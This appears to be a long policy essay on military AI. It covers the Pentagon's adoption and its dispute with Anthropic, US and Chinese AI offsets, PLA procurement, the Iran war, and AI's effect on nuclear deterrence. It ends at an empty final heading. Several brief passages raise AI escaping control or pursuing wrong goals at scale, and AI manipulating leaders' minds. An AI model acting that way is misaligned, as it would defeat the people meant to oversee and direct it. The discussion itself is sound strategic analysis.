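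Two systems show how far the Pentagon has adopted AI. The Maven Smart System is in regular use, and the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, describes it as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time. GenAI.mil is newer and more limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official describes telling staff not to bring in any product that they had not run through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or an inbox, and the official could not build agents on it. Seven weeks earlier, a GenAI.mil team had been teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access probably varied by location.

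The strategy also bases future funding mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects missions. Use is much easier to count than effect on missions, and a team that must run every document through AI will raise its recorded use whether or not its work improves.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Access was a bigger obstacle than the strategy allowed for. According to Vincent, Anthropic wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and when talks failed it designated the company a supply-chain risk. That label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

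In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products from their systems by 1 September, before the Pentagon's deadline. *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), from the Taiwanese site TechNews, reported the order, citing a memo that Breaking Defense had obtained.

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled against the government, calling its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not forbid contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

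In the other case, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials also urged the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, DefenseScoop, October 2026).

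Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster than either ChatGPT or Claude. He led the change and could be expected to praise it, but he also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

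Each side has a reasonable argument. A commander cannot let a supplier decide during a war which lawful missions its software will support. But if the government punishes companies for refusing its terms, others may avoid military work, as Google did with Maven after its employees protested. The dispute also shows that a country can lead in AI without its armed forces using its best models. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score on Epoch AI's index in November, most of the Pentagon had already stopped using the company's products. The practical loss may be small as long as other American companies offer comparable models.

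### Does software that helps install itself shorten the delay?

There are good reasons to think that an estimate of the 2050s, based on electricity, is too late. An electric generator could not rewire a factory or teach its workers, but an AI model can write the code that connects it to old databases, draft security documents, invent test cases and answer a trainee's questions. It also reaches most users over existing networks.

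The move away from Anthropic offers some support. In roughly half a year, the Pentagon changed the models behind nearly all of its classified AI work. But it already had the secure computers, data connections and trained users, so it was mostly replacing models rather than building the systems needed to use them.

The slower steps limit how much time AI can save, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a state needs five years to get full value from a new kind of AI, with two years for code, paperwork, contracts and testing and three for training, exercises and reorganisation. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls from 60 months to about 38. If it also halves the second stage, the total falls to about 20 months, which is still more than twice the current American lead. A rival that was six months behind but needed only 12 months would be ready first.

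Better models will not necessarily remove obstacles created by rules and permissions. The official who worked twelve times as fast at home already had a good model there. A better one would have widened the gap between the official's speed at home and at the office until the government allowed it on its systems.

### The argument that capability does not become power automatically

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, applies much the same reasoning to far more capable AI. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what the United States or China would gain from it. Neither would gain dominance simply by building it. A state would have to apply AGI to specific valuable tasks, and AGI would have to do them more cheaply than the alternatives. Sometimes AGI might not help at all. A brilliant plan for air defence, for example,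 is little use to a country that has run out of interceptors.

CNAS proposes five ways in which AGI could shift power between the two countries:

- It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could help one state consolidate influence over the global information environment.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could escape control or pursue the wrong goals on a large scale.
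- It could have political effects that follow from all the other changes.

Only one of these is directly military, and some could leave the first state to build AGI weaker than before. A state that built a system and lost control of it would probably be the first to suffer. Political effects could go either way, since a country that automated most of its jobs in a few years might become richer and much harder to govern. CNAS calls its method informed speculation, and the framework is more useful for finding ways a state could fail to turn AI into military power than for estimating how often that would happen.

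Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly accepts that AGI could produce strategic surprise, but only if its applications are visible and part of actual military capabilities.

### Could AGI remove the obstacles itself?

These arguments treat AGI as a tool that existing organisations must learn to use. Critics can reply that most of the delay comes from people doing slow work, such as writing code, reviewing documents, training recruits and building equipment. If AI could do all of this, it might not need to fit into the existing armed forces. A government could build a separate force of machines without requiring ships' captains to give up authority.

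Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the industrial version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. In his account, once robots can do physical work, economies might grow by tens of per cent a year, and fast-multiplying factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leader's economy would far exceed its rivals' within a decade at most. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to exceed human ability within about ten years and predicts an "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and war.

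This is a good answer to Horowitz's point about organisations, since the Royal Navy misjudged carriers because it was committed to battleships, and a new force would have no such commitment. It is a weaker answer on production, because Aschenbrenner concedes that many frictions could slow things down, and a decade would give a rival a long time to respond.

The reply is weakest on permission, because a government would still have to give the AI money, access to its networks and authority over weapons. A more capable model would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and might have made it more bitter by raising the stakes. Leaders could hand over control quickly, but that would make the loss of control that CNAS describes more likely.

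Fear of losing a war could persuade leaders to adopt AI faster. The US Navy completed its shift to radio only when the First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders forced it to. A government that expected a rival to field an automated army might drop most of its checks within weeks. Factory capacity would then limit how fast it could field AI systems, and nobody would know how well the untested systems worked until they were used in combat.

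The Pentagon has started to collect some relevant evidence. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth gave the AI office 30 days to define measures of how fast it deploys AI. The time from a model's release to its arrival on GenAI.mil would be easy to record, but it would be a poor measure of fighting power. A better measure would be the time until a brigade with the new model can win an exercise against an equally large brigade without it.

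## Can the United States or China use AI as an offset?

If AI helps both militaries equally, the balance between them will stay the same. But the United States and China hope AI will make up for different weaknesses, so it could work as an offset for one and not the other.

### What each side would be offsetting

China's main advantages in a war over Taiwan are distance and numbers. Its coast is roughly 160 kilometres from the island, while Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, is about 2,700 kilometres away. American bases in Japan are closer but well within range of Chinese missiles. Bitzinger (2016) called distance an innate advantage for China and argued that keeping strong conventional forces in the region mattered as much as better technology. CSIS's *The Next Offset* identifies China's mass and scale as the problem for the United States, and warns that the US defence industry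 is not ready for a long war. China builds more than half of the world's commercial shipping and the United States well under 1 per cent, so China could replace lost ships faster.

The American advantages are harder to count. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, while American forces have fought in every decade since. The United States also has allies around China's coast, submarines that are harder to detect than Chinese ones, and long-range bombers and missiles. China would therefore want AI to find hidden American forces, disrupt American networks and make up for its officers' lack of combat experience.

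### Work and Grant's account of China's strategy

Robert Work, who led the Third Offset, and his former aide Greg Grant argued in CNAS's *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019) that China had been pursuing its own offset since the 1990s. They said China's aim was to neutralize the technological advantage that the United States had used to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces.

They trace the strategy to a series of shocks. The 1991 war against Iraq showed Chinese leaders what guided weapons could do. In 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan, and the PLA could not track them. Three years later American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and China refused to believe it was a mistake.

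According to Work and Grant, the PLA planned first to compete from a position of inferiority, then to reach rough parity in guided weapons and the networks that direct them. In a final phase it would gain superiority and push American forces back to the line of islands that includes Guam, or beyond it. They identify five lines of effort:

- Acquire foreign technology, partly by spying, and draw on civilian industry to catch up quickly.
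- Cripple American battle networks through system destruction warfare.
- Build enough accurate long-range missiles to strike first and get through American defences.
- Keep some weapons secret until a war begins.
- Lead the world in AI and use it to gain military superiority.

China paid for this with defence spending that grew by at least 620 per cent after inflation between 1996 and 2015, or 11 per cent a year. That rate is above Wallace's threshold for an arms race, though American spending rose far more slowly over the same period.

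Work and Grant concede that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims as an offset strategy. They infer the strategy from what China has bought, but The Diplomat's *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?* (2019) notes that China has also acquired aircraft carriers and stealth fighters, which copy American forces. The later phases of the supposed strategy also look more like overtaking a rival than offsetting it. The missiles and the attacks on networks fit the term much better, because a missile that can threaten a carrier costs far less than a carrier.

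Chinese analysts have had similar trouble reading American intentions. According to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, some thought the Third Offset was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms race, or a hoax to hide American weaknesses. Others took it as a real attempt to gain technological superiority.

### What "intelligentised" warfare means

Chinese leaders describe three stages of military modernisation. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Stokes (2024) explains that mechanisation means fielding modern equipment, "informatisation" means linking it through networks, and "intelligentisation" means adding AI and other new technologies. Xi Jinping wants the PLA to have "basically" completed its modernisation by 2035 and to be a "world-class" force by the middle of the century.

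The PLA teaches this idea to its officers. Its National Defense University revised its military strategy textbook in 2020, and Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* quotes a postscript saying that the revision reflected the shift from the second stage to the third. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) interprets the textbook as making intelligentised warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The English version, China Aerospace Studies Institute's *2020 Science of Military Strategy*, is a machine translation, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

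AI also has a specific role in Chinese doctrine, with a clearer purpose than the Third Offset had. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the PLA regards information as the decisive element of modern war. Under its concept of "multi-domain precision warfare", it would use AI to find the weak points in an enemy's military system and then attack them. For example, software might work out that one relay station connects most of an enemy's radars to its missile batteries, and the PLA could then disable that station with a missile, jamming or a cyberattack.

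Other Chinese writing is much vaguer. Bassler and Noon (2021) found in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentisation. Theorists hoped for "leapfrog development", and one predicted that *Star Wars* would "become a reality". But an army cannot entirely skip the earlier stages of modernisation, because AI needs data from good sensors and working networks.

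### What the PLA is buying

China's military parade in September 2025 featured uncrewed ground vehicles, air and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Purchasing records are better evidence, because parades show what a government wants foreigners to see. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many of the requests correspond to American strengths.

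| American strength | What the PLA asked for |
|---|---|
| Submarines | AI that recognises them from sonar data and helps torpedoes home in |
| Surface fleet | Software that combines data from many sensors to track ships |
| Satellites | Algorithms that calculate orbits precisely, and tools to interfere with satellite signals |
| Experienced officers | Systems that forecast events and recommend decisions |
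| Alliances and public morale | Deepfake tools and software that maps how opinion spreads online |

One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying many ideas cheaply. But Probasco and colleagues could not tell which projects produced anything that worked. They saw no classified requests and found none for major weapons.

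The PLA is also seeking AI from China's civilian companies. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes PLA requests to use DeepSeek's models for translation, flight-path analysis and control of groups of uncrewed vehicles. But CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, which counted 2,857 AI contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations, found that older suppliers such as state-owned companies and research institutes still win the most work. Nearly four in five of the organisations won only one contract, so the PLA may be experimenting widely without yet buying much at scale.

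The most dramatic recent claims come from Americans with an interest in sounding the alarm. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, reports that Senator Mike Rounds told a defence conference in December that China was building its own version of the Joint Fires Network, which links American sensors and weapons. Rounds said that AI had entered the Chinese network over the past year "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". On the same panel, Horacio Rozanski, the head of Booz Allen, said that such networks would use advanced Nvidia chips. Rounds sits on the Senate's intelligence committee and may have seen good evidence. But senators who give such warnings often want more defence spending, and Booz Allen sells AI to the government. Their remarks are consistent with the purchasing records but do not show that the network would work in a war.

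If it did work, the gain could be large. A warship at 30 knots covers about 56 kilometres in an hour. If 45 minutes pass between a satellite sighting and a missile's arrival, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,500 square kilometres. Cutting the delay to 20 minutes shrinks the circle to about 1,100 square kilometres, so the missile's own sensor has a fifth as much sea to search. Sending the missile new positions in flight would help even more, but an enemy would try to jam those messages.

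### The PLA's doubts and weaknesses

Chinese experts have identified many of the obstacles themselves. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. Several of the writers doubted that the PLA could build trustworthy AI, protect its networks or keep its communications working in an intense war. They also worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and weak testing. The articles predate today's models, but better models cannot restore jammed radio links or supply data that nobody collected.

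Some PLA researchers hope eventually to have an AI "command brain" that would help direct whole battles. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes this as a distant prospect. The PLA wants to use simulations both to train troops who have never fought and to produce data for the command brain. But a simulation reflects its designers' beliefs about war, so an AI trained on it would learn the designers' mistakes.

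China's leaders want decision software partly because they do not trust their officers' judgement, according to Probasco and colleagues. The software could make the problem worse, because an officer who plans badly is also less likely to notice a bad plan from a computer. The PLA's newspaper has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, but *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) suggests that the PLA may be unable to keep that promise.

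System destruction warfare also creates a risk for the side that practises it. The more the PLA relies on networks to find targets, the more it stands to lose if the United States attacks those networks first.

### Scharre's case that AI levels the field

Paul Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026) that drones and AI will not give the United States another lead like the one it had in stealth aircraft and guided weapons. Few countries could make those, but almost anyone can make cheap drones, and commercial companies are spreading AI around the world. Scharre expects that within a few months China's armed forces will have models as capable as those the United States used against Iran. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) likewise argues that distillation is eroding the Pentagon's lead.

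The United States is behind in small drones. Scharre reports that Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to buy 340,000 small drones by 2027. The technology comes largely from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates, and even American-made drones often contain Chinese parts. If the United States relied on large numbers of small drones, it would therefore be competing in an industry that China leads.

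Scharre therefore thinks adoption is the deciding factor. He cites Stephen Biddle's research on land wars between 1956 and 1992, which found that the average gap in military technology between opponents was less than three years.

### What the war with Iran showed

Scharre's main recent evidence is the 39-day conflict that began on 28 February 2026. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran and controlled the skies. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 radar plane that the United States cannot soon replace. When Scharre wrote, Iran's government was still in power and controlled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

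The defence was also expensive. Scharre puts the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $35,000, though some recent estimates are as low as $7,000.

| American interceptor | Approximate price | Compared with a $35,000 drone | Compared with a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 times | 571 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 2.1 times |

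These ratios leave out the value of the drone's target, and firing a Patriot to save an E-3 is worth the cost. Running out of interceptors is a more serious problem. The United States used about half of its Patriot missiles and 50 to 80 per cent of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles. Scharre expects replacing them to take years. He recommends cheaper interceptors, more decoys and camouflage, and spreading forces out.

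The war supports Scharre's view of cheap weapons better than his view of AI. The United States was the side using language models, which helped it choose targets and plan strikes. Carnegie Endowment (2026) agrees that the Maven system sped up American targeting, but doubts that AI will soon transform the armed forces, especially their autonomous vehicles. The war suggests that better AI did not offset Iran's missiles and drones, but it offers little evidence of how the United States would fare against an enemy with equally good AI.

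Others disagree about how far to take the lesson. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race (2026)* describes the American military as "increasingly crippled by its own obsolescence", which is hard to reconcile with its control of Iranian airspace. In Foreign Affairs' *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), the issue that includes Scharre's essay, retired admiral Dennis Blair called panic over China's military edge misguided. An earlier Foreign Affairs essay argued that small drones have been so effective in Ukraine partly because neither side controls the air. That explanation does not cover Iran's longer-range weapons, which got through despite American control of the air.

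### Could scarce computing power preserve a lead?

The best argument for an AI offset is that models spread more easily than the chips needed to run them. Scharre himself accepts this. He compares computing power today to factory capacity in the industrial age, and thinks limiting China's computing power would help the United States even if both countries had equally good models.

Suppose two armed forces use the same model to watch video from drones and satellites, and each processor can handle ten feeds. The first force has 10,000 processors and can watch 100,000 feeds, while the second has 1,000 and can watch 10,000. If the battlefield produces 20,000 feeds, the first force can watch all of them and the second can watch only half. But this advantage shrinks as chips become more efficient, and disappears once both sides can watch every feed.

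The PLA wants American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for them between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which American rules bar from sale to China. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought ten million core-hours of supercomputer time, or about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. These are small amounts, and many other requests require Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick favour tighter export controls but acknowledge that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses American chips. In a war China's government could take over commercial data centres, so the country's total supply of chips matters more than what the PLA buys.

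Computing power is the part of AI that most resembles the electronics behind the precision offset. Making the best chips requires equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and those governments can withhold it. But American policy has been inconsistent. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, though none had arrived by April. Export controls also do little to prevent distillation, and drones can run small models on cheap chips.

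Scharre thinks the United States could perhaps extend a three-month lead to 18 months by restricting chips and making its models harder to copy. Eighteen months would be enough time to field new software several times, but not to design and build a new kind of force around it.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Suppose China prepares to invade Taiwan, the United States decides to help defend the island, and one side receives a much better AI model a month before the fighting starts.

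| Part of the fight | What better AI could change within weeks | What takes years to build |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ships and missile launchers | How quickly staff sort satellite, radar and sonar data | Satellites, patrol aircraft and undersea sensors |
| Missile attacks | The choice of targets, routes and timing | Missiles and launchers |
| Air and missile defence | Which threats to ignore and which interceptor to fire | Interceptors and radars |
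| Cyber operations | The discovery and repair of software flaws | Spare equipment and backup networks |
| Drones | Navigation and coordination under jamming | Factories and suppliers of parts |
| Transport and supply | Loading plans and routes | Ships, ports, fuel stocks and trained crews |

Better software can substitute for many additional weapons. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 anti-ship missiles, of which 30 per cent would hit a useful target. If new software distinguishes troop transports from decoys and raises that share to 45 per cent, the defenders get 450 hits instead of 300. Without the software, they would need 500 more missiles to get 450 hits, which would take a factory making 50 a month ten months to produce. But if China then changes its decoys, the share could fall back to 30 per cent. And once the defenders have fired all their missiles, better software cannot help until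 more arrive.

Better AI would probably help the defenders most in the first days of an invasion of Taiwan. China's large transport ships have to cross open water and are difficult to hide, while Taiwan can move small missile launchers among buildings and hills. China would benefit from using AI to find American ships and bases and disrupt the networks that connect them. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 CSIS exercise on Taiwan in which members of Congress practised responding to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The exercise cannot show how well such attacks would work.

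Both sides would have reasons to attack early. In the interview *China's Competitive Strategy (2019)*, Robert Work said that whichever side first damages the other's networks and command posts gains a compounding advantage. AI could strengthen the incentive to attack early if leaders expected their software to be out of date within weeks.

The outcome of a long blockade would depend more on stocks and factories. Even the war with Iran, a much weaker opponent than China, quickly drained American stocks of interceptors. If China could keep making missiles, drones and ships faster than the United States and its allies, the United States would have to keep its lead in AI models for months just to make up the difference. An American lead in AI could therefore help defeat a quick invasion but not be enough to break a blockade.

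### Would either offset last?

Neither country clearly meets all the conditions for a lasting offset that the earlier ones suggested.

| Condition | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is hard for the rival to obtain | Weak for models, stronger for computing power | Weak for models, stronger for cheap drones made in large numbers |
| Organisation can use it well | Combat experience helps, but the services resist some changes | Fast experiments help, but officers lack experience and their leaders' trust |
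| Military problem is clear | Clear for sinking an invasion fleet, less so for a blockade | Clear: find American forces and disconnect them |
| Willingness to use it is credible | Yes, for conventional weapons | Yes, for conventional weapons |
| Support lasts | Both parties back cheap drones, but funding is uncertain | Official goals run to mid-century |

The United States is weakest on the first condition, which mattered most to the success of precision weapons. A Hoover Institution paper on the Third Offset likewise predicted that the advantages of new technology would be shorter-lived than those of earlier offsets. SCSP's *Offset X Evolved* (2025) updates the Offset-X proposal, drawing on visits to the front in Ukraine and talks with Taiwanese officials. This may make the proposal more practical, but China can learn from the same war.

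China can benefit from AI without leading in it. It already has the missiles and factories, and it would fight close to home, so AI that is nearly as good as America's could strengthen those advantages. The PLA's inexperience is the main reason to doubt that this would work, and peacetime tests can only partly resolve that doubt.

AI therefore looks more useful to China for strengthening its existing offset than to the United States for cancelling it. That could change if American chip controls held and the United States also built large stocks of cheap missiles, drones and interceptors. The United States would then have enough weapons for its software to direct, but much of the offset would come from the weapons rather than the software.

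## Would nuclear weapons cancel an AI advantage?

Even if AI helped the United States win a war over Taiwan, China could still destroy American cities with nuclear missiles. A state with a large lead in AI would therefore not have a decisive strategic advantage unless it could prevent its rival from retaliating. It could try to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, shoot down any missiles that survived, or prevent anyone from ordering a launch.

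### Why a much weaker state can still deter

Armies once had to win on the battlefield before they could threaten an enemy's capital. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon follows the Cold War strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons let a state destroy cities without first defeating the army that protects them. The state needs only a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing an attack.

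North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it could not have held out against a determined major power without a strong ally. Now an invader would risk losing some of its own cities, and America's far larger arsenal does little to reduce that risk.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side with the weaker army can keep bidding and may win if it cares more. AI could make a state much stronger without making it any more willing to lose a city.

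### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of destroying them all. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each launcher.

| Number of launchers | 95% chance against each | 99% chance against each | 99.9% chance against each |
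|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | under 0.001% | 5% | 74% |

The outcomes would not be fully independent, because the attacker would use the same software, satellites and plan against many launchers, and this can raise the chance of destroying them all. Suppose the attack has a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly and a 5 per cent chance of a shared flaw that lets a fifth of the launchers escape. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance that none survives is now 95 per cent. The attacker is less likely to fail, but failure would leave about 20 launchers instead of one or two.

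Dependence between the launchers' fates can also lower the chance of destroying them all. If the attacker can reach any 99 of the 100 launchers but never all of them, each may still have a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, even though total success is impossible. The 99 per cent estimate may also omit an unnoticed shared flaw. If there is a one in five chance that such a flaw exists and cuts the figure for each launcher to 80 per cent, the overall chance of success falls from 37 to 29 per cent.

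*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for V, the value victory must have before a first strike is worth attempting: V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π. Here π is the chance of success, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike itself. If we ignore I, a 37 per cent chance of success requires a victory worth 1.7 times the damage from retaliation, while a 95 per cent chance requires one worth only 5 per cent of it. An attacker whose software predicted a 95 per cent chance could therefore be tempted to strike, but it would have to be sure the prediction was right.

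Strategists also disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the dispute in a March 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. The American government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If leaders accept that view, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made it possible to destroy every weapon in a single strike.

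### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are usually the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and their engines are so quiet that submarines occasionally collide underwater. A single submarine that escaped detection could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

AI could help find submarines by combining data from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that picks up faint wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) adds satellite lasers, which could detect submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones, which would follow each submarine once it was found.

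Winter-Levy doubts that underwater drones and sensors would expose every submarine. Most underwater drones have low endurance and limited means of communicating covertly, and an attacker would have to place some sensors in hostile waters. A defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their navies can protect them.

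There is a precedent for a temporary advantage. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But it never tracked them well enough for a complete first strike.

Trucks that carry nuclear missiles look easier for AI to find. China shows its launchers in parades, so an attacker could train software on pictures of them and use it to search more satellite images than people could review. Even a rough location might be enough, because the attacker could bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. The defender could respond by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster. On open ground, doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could have reached since the last sighting, though the effect would be smaller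 for trucks that keep to roads.

These countermeasures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (Lin 2025), a review of a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, points out that the defender also knows its own forces better and can test its tricks against them in private. The attacker can avoid much of the mathematical difficulty of combining data from many sensors by accepting approximate answers, but these would help less here than in an ordinary battle, because a strike that destroyed almost every launcher could still fail.

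### Stopping the missiles that survive

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. In that time, the defender has to detect it, predict its path and hit it, while cheap decoys fly alongside the warheads. Winter-Levy cites an estimated cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile defense system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

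Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release decoys. But the interceptors would keep moving, so most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. According to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 reliably.

Missile defence is more dangerous when combined with a first strike, because it has to stop only the missiles that survive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that a truly effective defence would let a state strike first without having to destroy its enemy's whole arsenal. Even an imperfect defence could help a great deal. Suppose a state has 100 launchers, each with one single-warhead missile, and its rival's defences stop 90 per cent of warheads. If the state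 fired every missile, about ten warheads would get through. If the rival struck first, with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the chance that no warhead got through in retaliation would be 90 per cent, up from 37 per cent without the defence.

That gain depends on the surviving launchers carrying few warheads. If each could release 20 warheads, the chance of stopping them all would be only 12 per cent, and the overall chance of escaping retaliation would be 41 per cent. Submarines and missiles with several warheads therefore do much to protect a second-strike capability.

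A rival could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans by itself. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

An attacker might disable the system that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders, rather than target the weapons themselves. The US system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help most with cyberattacks on it, but would not help a warhead reach a command post 700 metres underground.

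Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be most useful for buying time to hunt submarines and mobile launchers. The attacker would probably need to stay inside its rival's networks for a long time beforehand, and discovery could start a war. It could practise only on a model of the rival's system, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of closely guarded secrets.

Cutting nuclear forces off from their leaders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has reportedly kept it, and North Korea announced in 2022 that an attack on its command system would trigger an automatic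 nuclear strike.

### Fearon's case that mutual vulnerability will last

Fearon argues that even superintelligence would have limits. It could not break the laws of physics or predict complex events whose causes nobody had measured. If a general chose a plan by tossing a coin in private, the AI could not know the result before the order went out. A brilliant weapon design would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

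A disarming strike would face most of these limits at once. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. If an AI calculated a 99 per cent chance of success, nobody could check that number against experience. The rival would meanwhile add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and hide weapons in new places. Fearon therefore thinks it unlikely that AGI could give an attacker high confidence of success.

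He also objects when people answer each countermeasure by imagining a new power for AI, because then no defence can ever be good enough. He compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. His main exception is AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders and officers, which he concedes would defeat the countermeasures he can think of.

The point about testing is strong but incomplete. An attacker could practise tracking submarines for years and check its predictions each time one returned to port, but it could not rehearse destroying all the submarines within minutes, or see the decoys that a rival was saving for a real crisis.

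Fearon's argument depends most on the rival having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree with most of his conclusions but worry about periods in which AI improves faster than states can adapt. A rival would see new sensors across the oceans but might not notice new software for analysing existing data. A state could therefore become much better at finding its rival's launchers before the rival knew it needed more decoys.

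### The case that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

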